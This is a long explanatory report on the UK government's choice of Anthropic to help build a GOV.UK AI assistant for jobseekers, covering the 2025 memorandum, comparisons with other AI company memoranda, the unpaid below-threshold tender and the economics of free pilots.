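# The GOV.UK AI assistant for jobseekers that the UK government chose Anthropic to build

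## The January 2026 announcement and the bodies behind it

On 27 January 2026 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the American company Anthropic announced that they would work together on an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the website where the British government publishes guidance and offers many of its services. The assistant will be optional and is meant to help people through what DSIT called "crucial life moments", starting with the search for a job. DSIT expected a small pilot with real users to begin later in 2026.

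When DSIT put the project out to tender in August 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Britain could become the first country to use AI agents at scale, according to Government Transformation's *Agentic AI trial to support citizens with life admin*. An AI agent can carry out a task for its user as well as answer questions.

### The public bodies

GOV.UK opened in 2012 and gradually replaced the separate websites of ministries and agencies. Visitors can use it to look up the rules for a benefit, renew a passport or tax a car. The Government Digital Service (GDS), an in-house team of civil servants and software developers, runs the site. GDS describes itself on its page as "the digital centre of government".

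GDS also makes the GOV.UK app, which brings government services to the phone. The app has been in public beta, an early version open to anyone, since July 2025. In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT counted just over 300,000 downloads of the app and around twelve million accounts for GOV.UK One Login, the common sign-in for government services. Neither DSIT nor Anthropic specified in January whether the assistant would be on the website, in the app or in both, and the possible audience differs a good deal between them.

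In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the ministry that chose Anthropic. Rishi Sunak had created it in 2023 to bring science, technology and AI policy together, and by January 2026 it also housed GDS and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), GDS went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. According to Privacy Laws & Business's *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now works from the Cabinet Office, and Ian Murray, who had been responsible for digital government, went to the digital and culture department.

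The government argues that technology underlies every industry and public service, so its functions belong in the departments where they can have the most direct effect, and that AI adoption is urgent enough for the centre of government to lead it. Heloise Dunlop called the break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Her objection is directly relevant to projects like the assistant: the AI minister's responsibilities now straddle two departments, and neither hosts GDS. She added that GDS had struggled to change government's digital services when it sat in the Cabinet Office, so moving AI to the centre may not speed up its adoption. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the changes does not mention the assistant. GDS has presumably kept its part in the work, but it is unclear which minister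 would now decide whether to extend the assistant to the whole country.

Most British jobseekers who claim benefits already deal with another ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). It pays working-age benefits and runs the Jobcentres, where work coaches advise claimants and check that they are meeting the conditions of their benefit. Neither January announcement mentions the DWP, which is surprising for a service about finding work, since the department handles claimants' obligations, appointments and payments. The DWP is also turning Jobcentres into a general jobs and careers service and expanding the support that work coaches give, according to *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026), which the Cabinet Office and the DWP issued jointly.

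### Anthropic, Claude and the difference between answering and acting

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models. A large language model is an AI system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It draws only on its training unless its developers connect it to a source such as a website, and it can write fluent sentences that are false.

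Developers turn such a model into an agent by giving it a goal and access to other software. The model chooses a step, such as looking up a form, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs input from its user.

Someone who has moved house could ask a question-answering tool how to update their driving licence and then follow the procedure themselves, whereas an agent would make the change for them. GDS has built a question-answering tool, GOV.UK Chat, which is separate from the assistant. Baroness Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament on the government's behalf that its answers come only from guidance published on GOV.UK. The government's August 2025 release *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* describes an agent that updates the address on a digital driving licence,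 registers the person with a new doctor and puts them on the electoral register in the right constituency. A person has a chance to notice a wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent's mistake may already have changed an official record by the time they notice.

The house move was an example of what might follow if a first trial in employment and skills went well. It is less clear how much the jobseekers' assistant will do by itself. Anthropic calls it an "agentic system" that goes beyond answering questions, but the functions Anthropic lists are mostly guidance: career advice, explanations of available support, help getting into training, and directing people to the right service. Neither announcement says the assistant will submit applications or change records on anyone's behalf.

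### How each side presented the news

The government announced the assistant as part of a larger package. DSIT's press release, *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, opens with a fellowship for British AI specialists. Meta was funding the fellowship with $1 million, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, was to run it. The fellows would spend a year writing open-source tools, for example to help councils decide which roads and other infrastructure to repair first, or to let defence teams use AI on secured networks. DSIT named five of the researchers. Murray's quotation is about them and the "homegrown talent" they represent, and he does not mention Anthropic.

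The release covers the assistant in one summary point, three sentences in the body and a quotation from Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and Northern Europe. Most later coverage repeated the promises in those three sentences, which were that the assistant would serve jobseekers first, offer custom career advice, be entirely optional and be piloted later in the year. The words Claude and GDS do not appear in the release, and DSIT described the product only as an assistant "for public services", without naming GOV.UK. In the summary, DSIT wrote that Anthropic was working on "AI assistants", but in the body it described a single tool. The trade publication PublicTechnology understood the plan to be a suite of tools that would grow out of the first one.

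In its announcement, Anthropic supplied the missing details. It named GOV.UK and Claude, and traced the project back to the memorandum, a non-binding agreement on AI in public services that it had signed with the government in February 2025. It put safety in the first subheading. It also described knowledge transfer as a central goal, saying its engineers would work alongside civil servants and developers at GDS so that the government could eventually maintain the system without Anthropic. It promised that users would control what the assistant remembers about them and could opt out at any time, and said the assistant would be tested in phases before any wider release.

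DSIT was marking a week of technology announcements and wanted to promote British expertise, so an American supplier fitted awkwardly. Anthropic's announcement was partly advertising, and also listed its growing London office and its education projects in Iceland and Rwanda. Both announcements quoted White as saying that the partnership "demonstrates how frontier AI can be deployed safely for the public benefit". DSIT still expected the pilot to start later in the year, so nothing had yet been demonstrated to the public, and her sentence is best read as a statement of what Anthropic hoped to show.

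### "Help build" and "build"

DSIT wrote that the partnership would "help build and pilot" the assistant, and Anthropic likewise wrote that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot the tool. Much of the press dropped the word "help". The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* reported that the government had chosen Anthropic "to develop" the assistant. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*, wrote that the company had won a selection process to build and pilot it. Some outlets printed both versions on the same page. Futurescot's headline, *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*, omits "help", but the article's first sentence includes it. Dunton (2026), in *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services*, kept DSIT's wording in the text, but under a subheading about Claude's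 creator developing the tool.

Ministers were also inconsistent about who was doing the work. In *Government Departments*, a written parliamentary answer of 16 March 2026, Murray (2026) said that GDS was carrying out the pilot. Two days later Narayan (2026), a minister in the same department, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that "Anthropic are developing an AI assistant to transform GOV.UK services".

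"Help build" is the safest description of Anthropic's role because neither announcement sets out which tasks fall to its engineers and which to GDS, though the phrase leaves the size of Anthropic's contribution unclear. "Build" alone suggests an ordinary purchase, in which a company delivers a product and bills for it. This arrangement looks different because the tender offered suppliers no payment for the pilot, GDS staff share the work, and the stated aim is for the government to maintain the system itself. If the assistant gives someone bad advice, it will also matter who designed the part that failed.

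### The public record

The main dates up to the spring of 2026 are these:

- **13 February 2025:** DSIT and Anthropic sign the memorandum.
- **March 2025:** The government issues a market notice for the project.
- **August 2025:** DSIT puts the assistant out to tender as the "GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion".
- **27 January 2026:** DSIT and Anthropic announce their partnership.
- **16 March 2026:** Murray tells Parliament that the pilot is under way and will conclude soon.

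As of early December 2026, neither the government nor Anthropic appears to have published a specification setting out what the assistant can do, which data and systems it can reach and where its developers have limited it. No evaluation seems to have appeared either. When asked about user satisfaction, the volume of calls to government helplines and the accuracy of the information given to citizens, Murray replied that the pilot was about learning what the technology might be worth to people, and that its final reporting would consider accuracy and value. More than eight months later, there are still no public figures for satisfaction, call volume or accuracy.

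Much more has been published about GOV.UK Chat. On the day of Murray's answer, the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported on two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people had asked 26,000 questions. The tool started on OpenAI's technology but now runs on Claude, like the assistant for jobseekers, so its results are the nearest available evidence of how that assistant might perform. But because GOV.UK Chat answers from published guidance, its results cannot show how well an agent gives personal career advice or guides someone through a government process.

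The government has announced other AI schemes for jobseekers that are easy to confuse with this one. A pilot in Barnsley, in northern England, is due to start in September 2026. It will take referrals from Jobcentres and teach jobseekers to use AI tools to find vacancies, improve CVs and practise for interviews. The Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026) describes a twelve-month partnership, starting in January 2027, in which government AI engineers will build tools for 16 to 24-year-olds and their advisers. Trained professionals will still make every decision about a young person's support.

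## The February 2025 memorandum between the UK government and Anthropic

Anthropic traces the assistant back to a memorandum of understanding of about 400 words. Peter Kyle signed it for DSIT on 13 February 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed for the company. A memorandum of understanding states in writing what two parties intend to do together, and is usually not legally binding.

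Kyle announced the agreement at the Munich Security Conference, where he also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, credited the agreement to a new Sovereign AI unit and promised to seek further agreements with leading AI companies. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the partnership was the government's first of this kind, that it was not exclusive, and that no one had mentioned financial terms.

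### What the text contains

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has three sections. The first, a preamble about AI's potential to change government and the economy, has no practical consequences.

In the second section, the one relevant to the assistant, the two sides state that they "are collaborating to explore" how advanced AI tools could improve people's access to government information and services online. They also want to develop good practice for the public sector's use of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The government promises to put privacy, public trust and responsiveness to public needs first when it develops such tools. Anthropic makes no matching promise, and the text includes no way to test whether the government has kept its promise.

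Under the same section, Anthropic continues its research with the AI Security Institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. On the day the government published the memorandum, it also announced that the Institute would not focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told Meyer that this could leave a range of harms to people unaddressed. His complaint was about the AI Security Institute's new remit, but it also matters for a government assistant, because research on security risks would not necessarily reveal whether the assistant gave worse advice to some groups than to others.

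The third section lists areas the parties "intend" to explore:

- scientific research, combining Anthropic's technology with British research and data
- the supply chain for advanced AI and the country's future infrastructure
- support for start-ups, universities and other organisations
- Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations with Claude to study how people use AI across the economy.

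The Economic Index is the only item in the memorandum related to employment, and it gives ministers statistics about work rather than helping jobseekers. The data come from users of one company's product, so they give only a partial view of the British labour market.

The memorandum does not mention Claude. Anthropic did in its statement about the signing, where it presented the collaboration as a study of what Claude could do for people using government services online. The company also said that Swindon Borough Council was already using Claude to turn complex documents into formats that people with learning disabilities can read more easily. A British public body evidently did not need a national memorandum to adopt the model.

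### Legal force

The memorandum's last clause describes it as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Neither party could sue the other for doing nothing, and the memorandum would not affect any contract between them. The clause's awkward final sentence, "It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", most naturally means that DSIT remained free to buy from Anthropic, a competitor or nobody.

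Later government memorandums with AI companies are clearer about procurement. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition for government work. The Australian Government's April 2026 memorandum with Anthropic rules out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions. The looser wording of the UK's February 2025 memorandum gives outsiders less to cite against preferential treatment, though it is not evidence that DSIT meant to favour Anthropic.

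The memorandum sets no budget, deadline or end date, and does not mention a jobseeker service. It is also not obvious which department is now responsible for it, since the break-up of DSIT left AI adoption with the Cabinet Office and GDS with another department. Because the agreement is voluntary, it hardly needs a legal successor, but it will continue only if a minister wants it to.

### Did the 2026 deal "convert" the memorandum?

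Some reports of the January 2026 announcement presented the assistant as a way of putting the memorandum into effect. Dicki (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Wins UK Government Contract for AI-Powered GOV.UK Assistant* that the deal "converts" the memorandum "into an active deployment". AI News (2026) described DSIT as "operationalising" the memorandum.

These accounts have the order of events right, and the memorandum's subject matter does overlap with the assistant's. But the memorandum did not oblige the government to give Anthropic a contract. DSIT put the assistant out to a separate, open tender in August 2025, and it could have chosen another company without breaking any promise to Anthropic.

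Anthropic's wording is more careful. It calls the assistant "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since the signing, and also says that DSIT selected the company. Both can be true, since months of discussion may have shaped what DSIT wanted and what Anthropic offered, and a competition may still have decided the winner.

The memorandum is good evidence that both sides were interested in online government services by February 2025, but it doesn't explain why DSIT chose Anthropic in the tender that followed. Other companies had a chance to bid, but they may not have competed on equal terms with Anthropic, which had already been discussing public services with DSIT. Anthropic's announcement, written after it had won, reflects how the company wanted people to see the project. Only DSIT's records of its earlier contacts with Anthropic and its comparison of the bids could show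 whether the relationship helped Anthropic win.

Officials may also have already been planning something like the assistant when Kyle signed the memorandum, since the government issued its first market notice for the project only a month later, in March 2025. The memorandum and the tender could then both have grown out of the same plan. Public statements from the period do not settle the question. When an MP asked in July 2025 what progress the collaboration had made, Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, replied in general terms about sovereign AI and did not mention an assistant. She may have had good reason to say little, because the tender was a month away.

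A similar claim about GOV.UK Chat looks weaker. Kirkwood (2025) wrote in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* that Anthropic's partnership had led to the use of its models in a new government smartphone app. Baroness Lloyd (2025) told Parliament in *Electronic Government* that GDS had tested OpenAI's models in earlier versions of the tool before evaluating Claude. She listed the criteria as performance, security, data protection, cost and fit with government standards. A minister would be unlikely to include a memorandum in that list, so her answer does not rule out some influence. But OpenAI had also signed a memorandum by then, and GDS still tried a competitor's model.

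### The OpenAI memorandum, clause by clause

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 21 July 2025, is longer than the Anthropic memorandum and covers much more of the state.

| Subject | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore better online access to government information and services | Identify uses across government and business, including help for civil servants, small firms and citizens; may extend to justice, defence and education |
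| Principles | Government to prioritise public needs, privacy and trust | Public engagement and trust; possible work on deployment in line with UK safety standards; no privacy clause |
| Security | Continue research with the AI Security Institute | Work on risks with government; may add a programme for sharing technical information |
| Infrastructure | One line on supply chains and future infrastructure | A full section, including possible participation in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres |
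| Science | Combine Anthropic's technology with UK research and data | No separate clause |
| Start-ups | Support for start-ups and universities | Resources for UK developers and start-ups |
| Economic data | Anthropic's Economic Index | None |
| Legal force | Voluntary and non-binding; procurement left open | The same wording |

OpenAI's text has firmer verbs in places. OpenAI and DSIT "will collaborate" to identify uses of AI, whereas Anthropic and DSIT were collaborating "to explore" them. But the firmer wording adds little, because most of the concrete items that follow are things the partnership "may include".

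The two agreements also led to different results. In reply to a freedom of information request from the consultancy Valliance, DSIT confirmed that it had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum in the seven months after the announcement, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). The reply covers only DSIT, and ministers have separately cited OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice. It also depends on what counts as a trial under the memorandum, which doesn't require any. On a strict reading, the jobseekers' assistant might not count as a trial under Anthropic's memorandum either, because the government awarded the work through a tender.

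### Google DeepMind, Cohere, NVIDIA and ElevenLabs

The Google DeepMind memorandum of December 2025 is the most specific of the group. It runs for 36 months and lists the scientific AI tools that British researchers will get priority access to. It also includes a plan to develop a version of Gemini, Google's language model, around England's national curriculum. Google and DSIT may not process personal data between them without a separate agreement, and neither makes a financial commitment. The Anthropic memorandum has none of these terms.

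The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) names GDS and the government's Incubator for AI as possible partners for Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, in developing and piloting tools across departments. Cohere's memorandum therefore gave it a more explicit route to the team behind GOV.UK than Anthropic's did, but the government chose Anthropic to build the assistant. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025) has little to do with public services. The chipmaker agreed to support university research on telecommunications, including 6G networks.

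In June 2026 DSIT agreed a memorandum on the same subject with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, so Anthropic's memorandum was not exclusive. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) covers access to "government information and services online" in almost the same words as Anthropic's, but gives more attention to disability, low literacy and languages other than English.

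### What ministers told Parliament in March 2026

On 9 March 2026 an MP asked whether DSIT had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under their memoranda. Narayan replied on 18 March without answering yes or no. He said the memoranda supported cooperation with industry, referred the MP to the published texts, and gave the GOV.UK assistant as an example of work under way.

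The published memorandum with Anthropic contains no measurable deliverable, so referring to it amounts to an indirect no, unless the parties agreed something privately. The assistant is a real project, but citing it does not tell Parliament what Anthropic had to produce, by when, or how anyone would judge it. Narayan came closest to giving a number when he said that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed "dozens" of security weaknesses, found with the AI Security Institute's help, before releasing their models. That collaboration began before the memorandum, in which the parties promised only to continue it.

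In another question that day, an MP asked how many of DSIT's AI memoranda and service agreements were with companies headquartered in Britain. Narayan listed the five companies that had signed memoranda by then (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic) and said all had "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK". Narayan did not say how many were headquartered in Britain and gave no figures for service agreements. Of the five, only Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, and the party to its memorandum is its American parent, Google LLC of California.

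### Privileged access and accountability

Most public criticism of these memoranda came in July 2025, after the OpenAI signing. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, called that agreement "very thin on detail" and wanted guarantees about data security, as reported in Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. Martha Dark, executive director of the technology and rights campaign group Foxglove, saw the agreement as evidence of a "credulous approach" to technology companies' sales pitches. Onwurah's complaint about detail applies at least as well to the Anthropic memorandum, which is shorter.

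Kirkwood, a competition researcher, was troubled by informal agreements reached out of public view, and suggested that Kyle's closeness to American companies might be giving them an advantage. Her strongest example was a Google Cloud agreement that the government had not put out to tender because, a government source told the Guardian, no money was changing hands. If free work does not have to go to tender, a company can offer its product at no charge and be well established before anyone considers a paid contract.

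The assistant fits this pattern only in part. Its pilot was also unpaid, but DSIT held a tender. The tender also distinguishes the assistant from the more than 280 AI contracts in *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026), a report by the campaign group Good Law Project on deals that public bodies had signed without any competitive process since Labour came to power. The remaining objection concerns the months before the tender, when Anthropic had a standing relationship with the buyer and could learn what the buyer wanted.

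Ministers have defended the partnerships. In OpenAI's announcement of its agreement, Kyle argued that Britain could not shape the development of AI without the companies that lead the field. In March 2026, an MP asked what assessment DSIT had made of how working with a few large American companies would affect competition. Narayan described the memoranda as "a framework for voluntary collaboration", said the usual competition and procurement rules still applied, and pointed to a £500 million fund for British AI companies.

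He did not mention an assessment. The procurement rules address the fear that a memorandum can replace a tender, and the government did hold a tender for the assistant. The rules do less to address concerns about accountability, because a voluntary agreement without targets gives Parliament very little basis for judging either the company or the minister who signed it.

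## How the supplier was chosen in a tender that paid nothing

DSIT put the assistant out to tender at an estimated value of £0. The winner would lend the government its AI specialists for up to a year without charge, and would get the first chance to show that its technology could support a national service. DSIT published a notice in March 2025 to sound out the market and another in August 2025 to invite bids. It appears to have published nothing more about the competition until a press release named Anthropic in January 2026.

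### The March 2025 market notice

DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) came out on 25 March, almost six weeks after Kyle signed the memorandum with Anthropic. It was a preliminary market engagement notice, which lets a buyer tell companies about a possible contract without committing to offer one.

A National AI Tender was a new kind of procurement, in which the government ran a pilot with AI companies and hoped to go on to buy the technology for the whole country. It grew out of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's AI strategy of January 2025, which recommended a method called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Under this method, officials survey the available technology, test it on a small scale, and extend it if the test succeeds.

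DSIT described the scan largely in the past tense. It had consisted of "two-way partnerships with AI vendors", in which officials learned what agents could do, and research by the GOV.UK app team into personalised guides. DSIT did not name the vendors, but Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it had just signed the memorandum. If Anthropic was one of them, it was discussing agents with the buyer before other companies knew there might be a tender.

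DSIT aimed the notice at a small group of companies. It encouraged organisations developing advanced agents with their own large language models to take part, and warned that the early engagement "would not be relevant" to consultancies or to firms offering digital services, deployment, integration or licensing, unless they joined another bidder. Most of the companies that usually build government software are in those categories. A British firm that built good services on other companies' models would have needed to partner with a model developer, and the developers most likely to partner with it were also the most likely to bid themselves.

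The restriction made some sense, because DSIT wanted to find out how far the newest models could be trusted with public services, and the engineers who train a model know more about its weaknesses than a reseller does. But the hard part of a service for jobseekers may be something like connecting old government systems or designing for people who are anxious about money. Integrators and specialist design firms have more experience of that work, and DSIT said that later procurements might suit them.

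DSIT held a 30-minute webinar for interested companies on 31 March, six days after the notice appeared, and allowed each organisation two attendees. Companies that missed it could still compete, because DSIT recorded the session and didn't invite bids until almost five months later. DSIT accepted no liability for the costs of taking part and no obligation to hold a tender.

### The August 2025 invitation to bid

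The tender notice, DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), followed late in the afternoon of 18 August. Bidders could ask questions until 4 September and had to submit by noon on 12 September, just under 25 days after publication. By then the project had changed in several ways.

| | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | AI agents, leading to a version of GOV.UK Chat that can act for its users | A "virtual companion" integrated with the GOV.UK app |
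| First users | People aged 16 to 34, for education, apprenticeships and careers | People entering or re-entering the workforce |
| Suppliers | Companies with their own language models; others only in partnership | "Suitable organisations" |
| Estimated value | £0 | £0 |
| Estimated dates | 16 May 2025 to 15 May 2026 | 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2026, with a possible extension to 1 April 2027 |
| Procedure | "Competitive flexible procedures" | Below-threshold open competition |

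The age limit had gone, which made the possible audience much larger. DSIT had stopped describing the product as a form of GOV.UK Chat, though the March wording helps explain why people still confuse the two. It now planned to put the assistant in the app, but the January 2026 announcements did not confirm this.

DSIT was to choose the winner by technical evaluation. The criteria were in a tender pack on its procurement portal rather than in the public notice, so the notice does not show whether safety, experience with public services or model performance counted most. For GOV.UK Chat, Lloyd at least gave Parliament a list of the factors considered in choosing the model.

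Two days earlier, in *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, the government had asked for an AI company to dedicate specialists to building a prototype over six to twelve months, in a joint team with the government's own experts. The government would keep ownership of the product. It did not explain whether "product" covered only the software around the model, but it seems very unlikely that a company would give away its main language model for an unpaid pilot.

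The estimated start date was 1 October, less than three weeks after the deadline for bids. DSIT announced Anthropic's selection almost four months after 1 October. The two sides may have signed later than planned, or they may have started work before the announcement. An earlier start is quite possible, given that Murray told Parliament in mid-March that the pilot would conclude soon.

### What "below threshold" means

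Most of the UK's *Procurement Act 2023* applies only to "public contracts", according to Procurement Pathway's *Procurement Act 2023*, a government guide for buyers. The Act defines a public contract as one that a public body enters into "for pecuniary interest", roughly meaning for money or something worth money, and whose estimated value reaches a set threshold. For services bought by central government, the threshold was £138,760 when Parliament passed the Act, and ministers have since updated the figures. Contracts below the threshold fall under a short set of lighter rules.

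Those rules give departments a lot of freedom. The government's *Guidance on Below-Threshold Contracts* (2026) allows a department to award such a contract without competition, ask a few companies it already knows for quotes, or accept bids only from UK-based suppliers. DSIT's notice doesn't limit bids to UK-based suppliers. DSIT could apparently have given the unpaid pilot straight to Anthropic, so its decision to hold an open competition counts in its favour.

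The department also could not formally exclude the consultancies it had discouraged in March. For a contract of this kind, the *Procurement Act 2023* forbids a department to limit who may bid by first assessing their finances or technical ability, though it can weigh those things when it picks the winner. A consultancy without its own model was therefore free to bid in August, but it might have scored badly on criteria written with model developers in mind.

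The publicity rules are looser still. A central government department has to publish notices about a below-threshold contract only if it is worth at least £12,000 including VAT. It must then publish one notice before advertising the contract and another, called a contract details notice, normally within 30 days of signing it. Murray confirmed to Parliament that the published record of contracts above £12,000 includes the winning supplier's name.

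At £0, the pilot fell below even this limit. DSIT probably had no legal duty to publish either notice, so its August notice was voluntary. Local Government Lawyer, a legal news service, found that many authorities publish notices for small contracts when they don't have to. An unpaid pilot is arguably not a contract "for pecuniary interest" and so falls outside the Act altogether, although a supplier that expects paid work later does have a financial motive. DSIT treated the pilot as a below-threshold contract, but on either reading it had no legal duty to announce the award.

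The estimated price determines how much a department has to disclose, and a free pilot has no price, however important the service it may lead to. DSIT published the value and dates of a small paid contract in *API Access OpenRouter* (2025), two weeks after signing it on 24 October 2025. The contract bought a year's access to AI models for £104,000 before VAT. When the Government Digital Service (2026) bought AI coding assistants for software teams across the public sector, it disclosed the supplier (Softcat), the price (£700,000) and the term (six months). Both purchases will probably matter less to the public than an assistant for the country's jobseekers.

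### The change of procedure

In March, DSIT called the project one of the first uses of "competitive flexible procedures" under the new Act. Such a procedure, which is part of the rules for public contracts, lets a buyer design its own competition in several rounds, with demonstrations or negotiations between them. By August the procedure was a "below threshold – open competition".

The earlier phrase most likely referred to the whole programme, including a paid national service, and DSIT probably saw no need for an elaborate procedure when it advertised only the pilot. The March notice containing that phrase had already valued the work at £0 and marked it as below the threshold, so the change doesn't appear to be a retreat from scrutiny. DSIT could still use an elaborate procedure for the national stage.

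The change meant outsiders could learn less about the award, because buyers must disclose more about a public contract than about a below-threshold one. The law gives some protection if the pilot grows. A department may raise the value of a below-threshold contract above the threshold only on grounds set out in the Act, and it must publish a contract change notice. The government therefore could not lawfully turn the free pilot into a multimillion-pound service through a series of private amendments. It would have to show that the amendment was allowed, or hold a new procurement in which Anthropic would start with a large advantage.

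### A year's unpaid work for small firms

In both notices, DSIT marked the project as suitable for small and medium-sized businesses, and for charities and social enterprises. The law required DSIT to consider, before inviting bids, whether it could reduce the barriers that smaller companies face, but did not require it to remove any.

The largest barrier was that the work was unpaid. A company with a few dozen staff would have to pay several of its best engineers for a year, with no income from the work and no guarantee of a contract afterwards. In *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), techUK, the technology industry's trade association, told its members that the main tender was pro bono and that this would limit participation.

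techUK described two tiers of work. The first was the unpaid partnership, lasting twelve months, in which a leading AI company would tackle the riskiest technical problems and have a "clear pathway to production deployment". The second would consist of paid contracts for other firms, perhaps for security, accessibility, data engineering, integration or independent testing. DSIT encouraged companies to register for these even if they did not bid for the first tier. But the paid contracts still needed approval and nobody had confirmed them. It is not clear whether any followed.

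Under this plan, a large firm would lead the project, but small firms could earn money from it. Some of the second-tier work would be valuable in its own right, especially evaluation, which would be more credible from a firm independent of Anthropic than from Anthropic. The tender was labelled "suitable for small firms", which makes very little sense for the tender itself but some sense for the programme as a whole.

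*Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a £100 million scheme, launched a year later, that gives smaller British AI companies money upfront and lets them keep the intellectual property they create. Downing Street argued that such firms often lack the turnover, cash reserves and track record to compete with bigger ones. The assistant's tender offered no money, and the government would own the result. The schemes' aims differ, since the later one is partly meant to help British companies grow, but Downing Street's argument applies just as well to the earlier tender.

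### Why a company would work for nothing

A free pilot is an investment for the supplier. Anthropic has to pay for its engineers, and possibly for computing, but it learns how government systems work, gets to know the officials who may later buy a national service, and gains a prominent public customer to show to other governments. techUK made much the same pitch to large companies, promising them a chance to "establish the template" for public services that use AI.

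Suppose, using invented figures, that an unpaid pilot costs a company £3 million and a national contract would bring it £30 million in profit. The pilot is then worth doing if it raises the company's chance of winning that contract by more than ten percentage points, before counting any gain in reputation. A small firm with the same odds might still be unable to bid, because it could not survive the loss if it didn't win the contract.

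The clearest benefit for the government is that it can test an unproven idea without paying a supplier. If the assistant is unreliable, officials can drop it without defending a large bill, which may make them more willing to admit failure. They also work with engineers whom the civil service would struggle to hire. Kyle presented the project as a collaboration between the world's best AI developers and the government's own teams, and promised to go further only if the technology proved safe and reliable.

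The pilot still isn't completely free, because GDS has to pay its own staff for their part of the work. The government would also have ongoing costs for any product it kept. An unpaid supplier is also harder to hold to its promises. A customer can normally withhold payment when work is late or poor, but DSIT had no fee to withhold, so it had to rely on Anthropic's hope of future business and concern for its reputation. Those incentives are strong while a national contract seems likely, but would weaken if the company lost interest.

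The government may also end up paying more later. A normal tender shows a department what several companies would charge. This one could not, unless the unpublished tender pack asked for future prices. If the government goes ahead with a national service, it will know a great deal about Anthropic's product but little about what rivals would charge. Other companies may also decide that Anthropic is bound to win and not bid. On a £100 million contract, a price three per cent higher would cancel the £3 million saved in the example above.

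### What happened after other cheap deals

Anthropic's dealings with the US government are the closest comparison. In August 2025, the same month DSIT opened its tender, Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for $1. That offer would end on 31 October 2026 and a 40% discount on ordinary usage charges would replace it, according to *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026). Federal civilian agencies' use of Claude had grown about 20-fold in a year, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026).

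Anthropic estimates that the new discount will save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40% reduction, public bodies would pay about $1.5 billion for usage that would have cost $2.5 billion at full price. Within fifteen months, a nominal price in 2025 has led to an agreement from which Anthropic expects very large revenues.

The $1 offer may not have created the demand, since AI models improved enormously over the same period and agencies might have adopted Claude anyway. The offer also didn't shut out competitors. OpenAI has a similar agreement with a 50% discount, which should put some pressure on Anthropic's prices. But the US health department has said it plans to buy Claude models through a sole-source contract, without inviting competing bids, which is the outcome critics of free pilots worry about most.

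Federal agencies were also getting a finished product, which they could replace fairly easily with another company's. In Britain, Anthropic's engineers are helping to build a service around one government's systems, so Anthropic's head start is likely to be more valuable. Anthropic doesn't always begin with a free offer. Collins (2026), in *California government will get half price Claude AI*, reported that the state's government got Claude at a 50% discount in June 2026, so officials could at least see a price from the beginning.

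Britain has a precedent in the American data company Palantir, which, according to the online magazine DESIblitz, charged the government £1 for its services during the pandemic and later won a £330 million contract with the National Health Service. The early work may have helped, but Palantir had to compete for the later contract, and its product may simply have been the strongest. As with the assistant, an outsider can't easily separate the effect of merit from the effect of having got there first.

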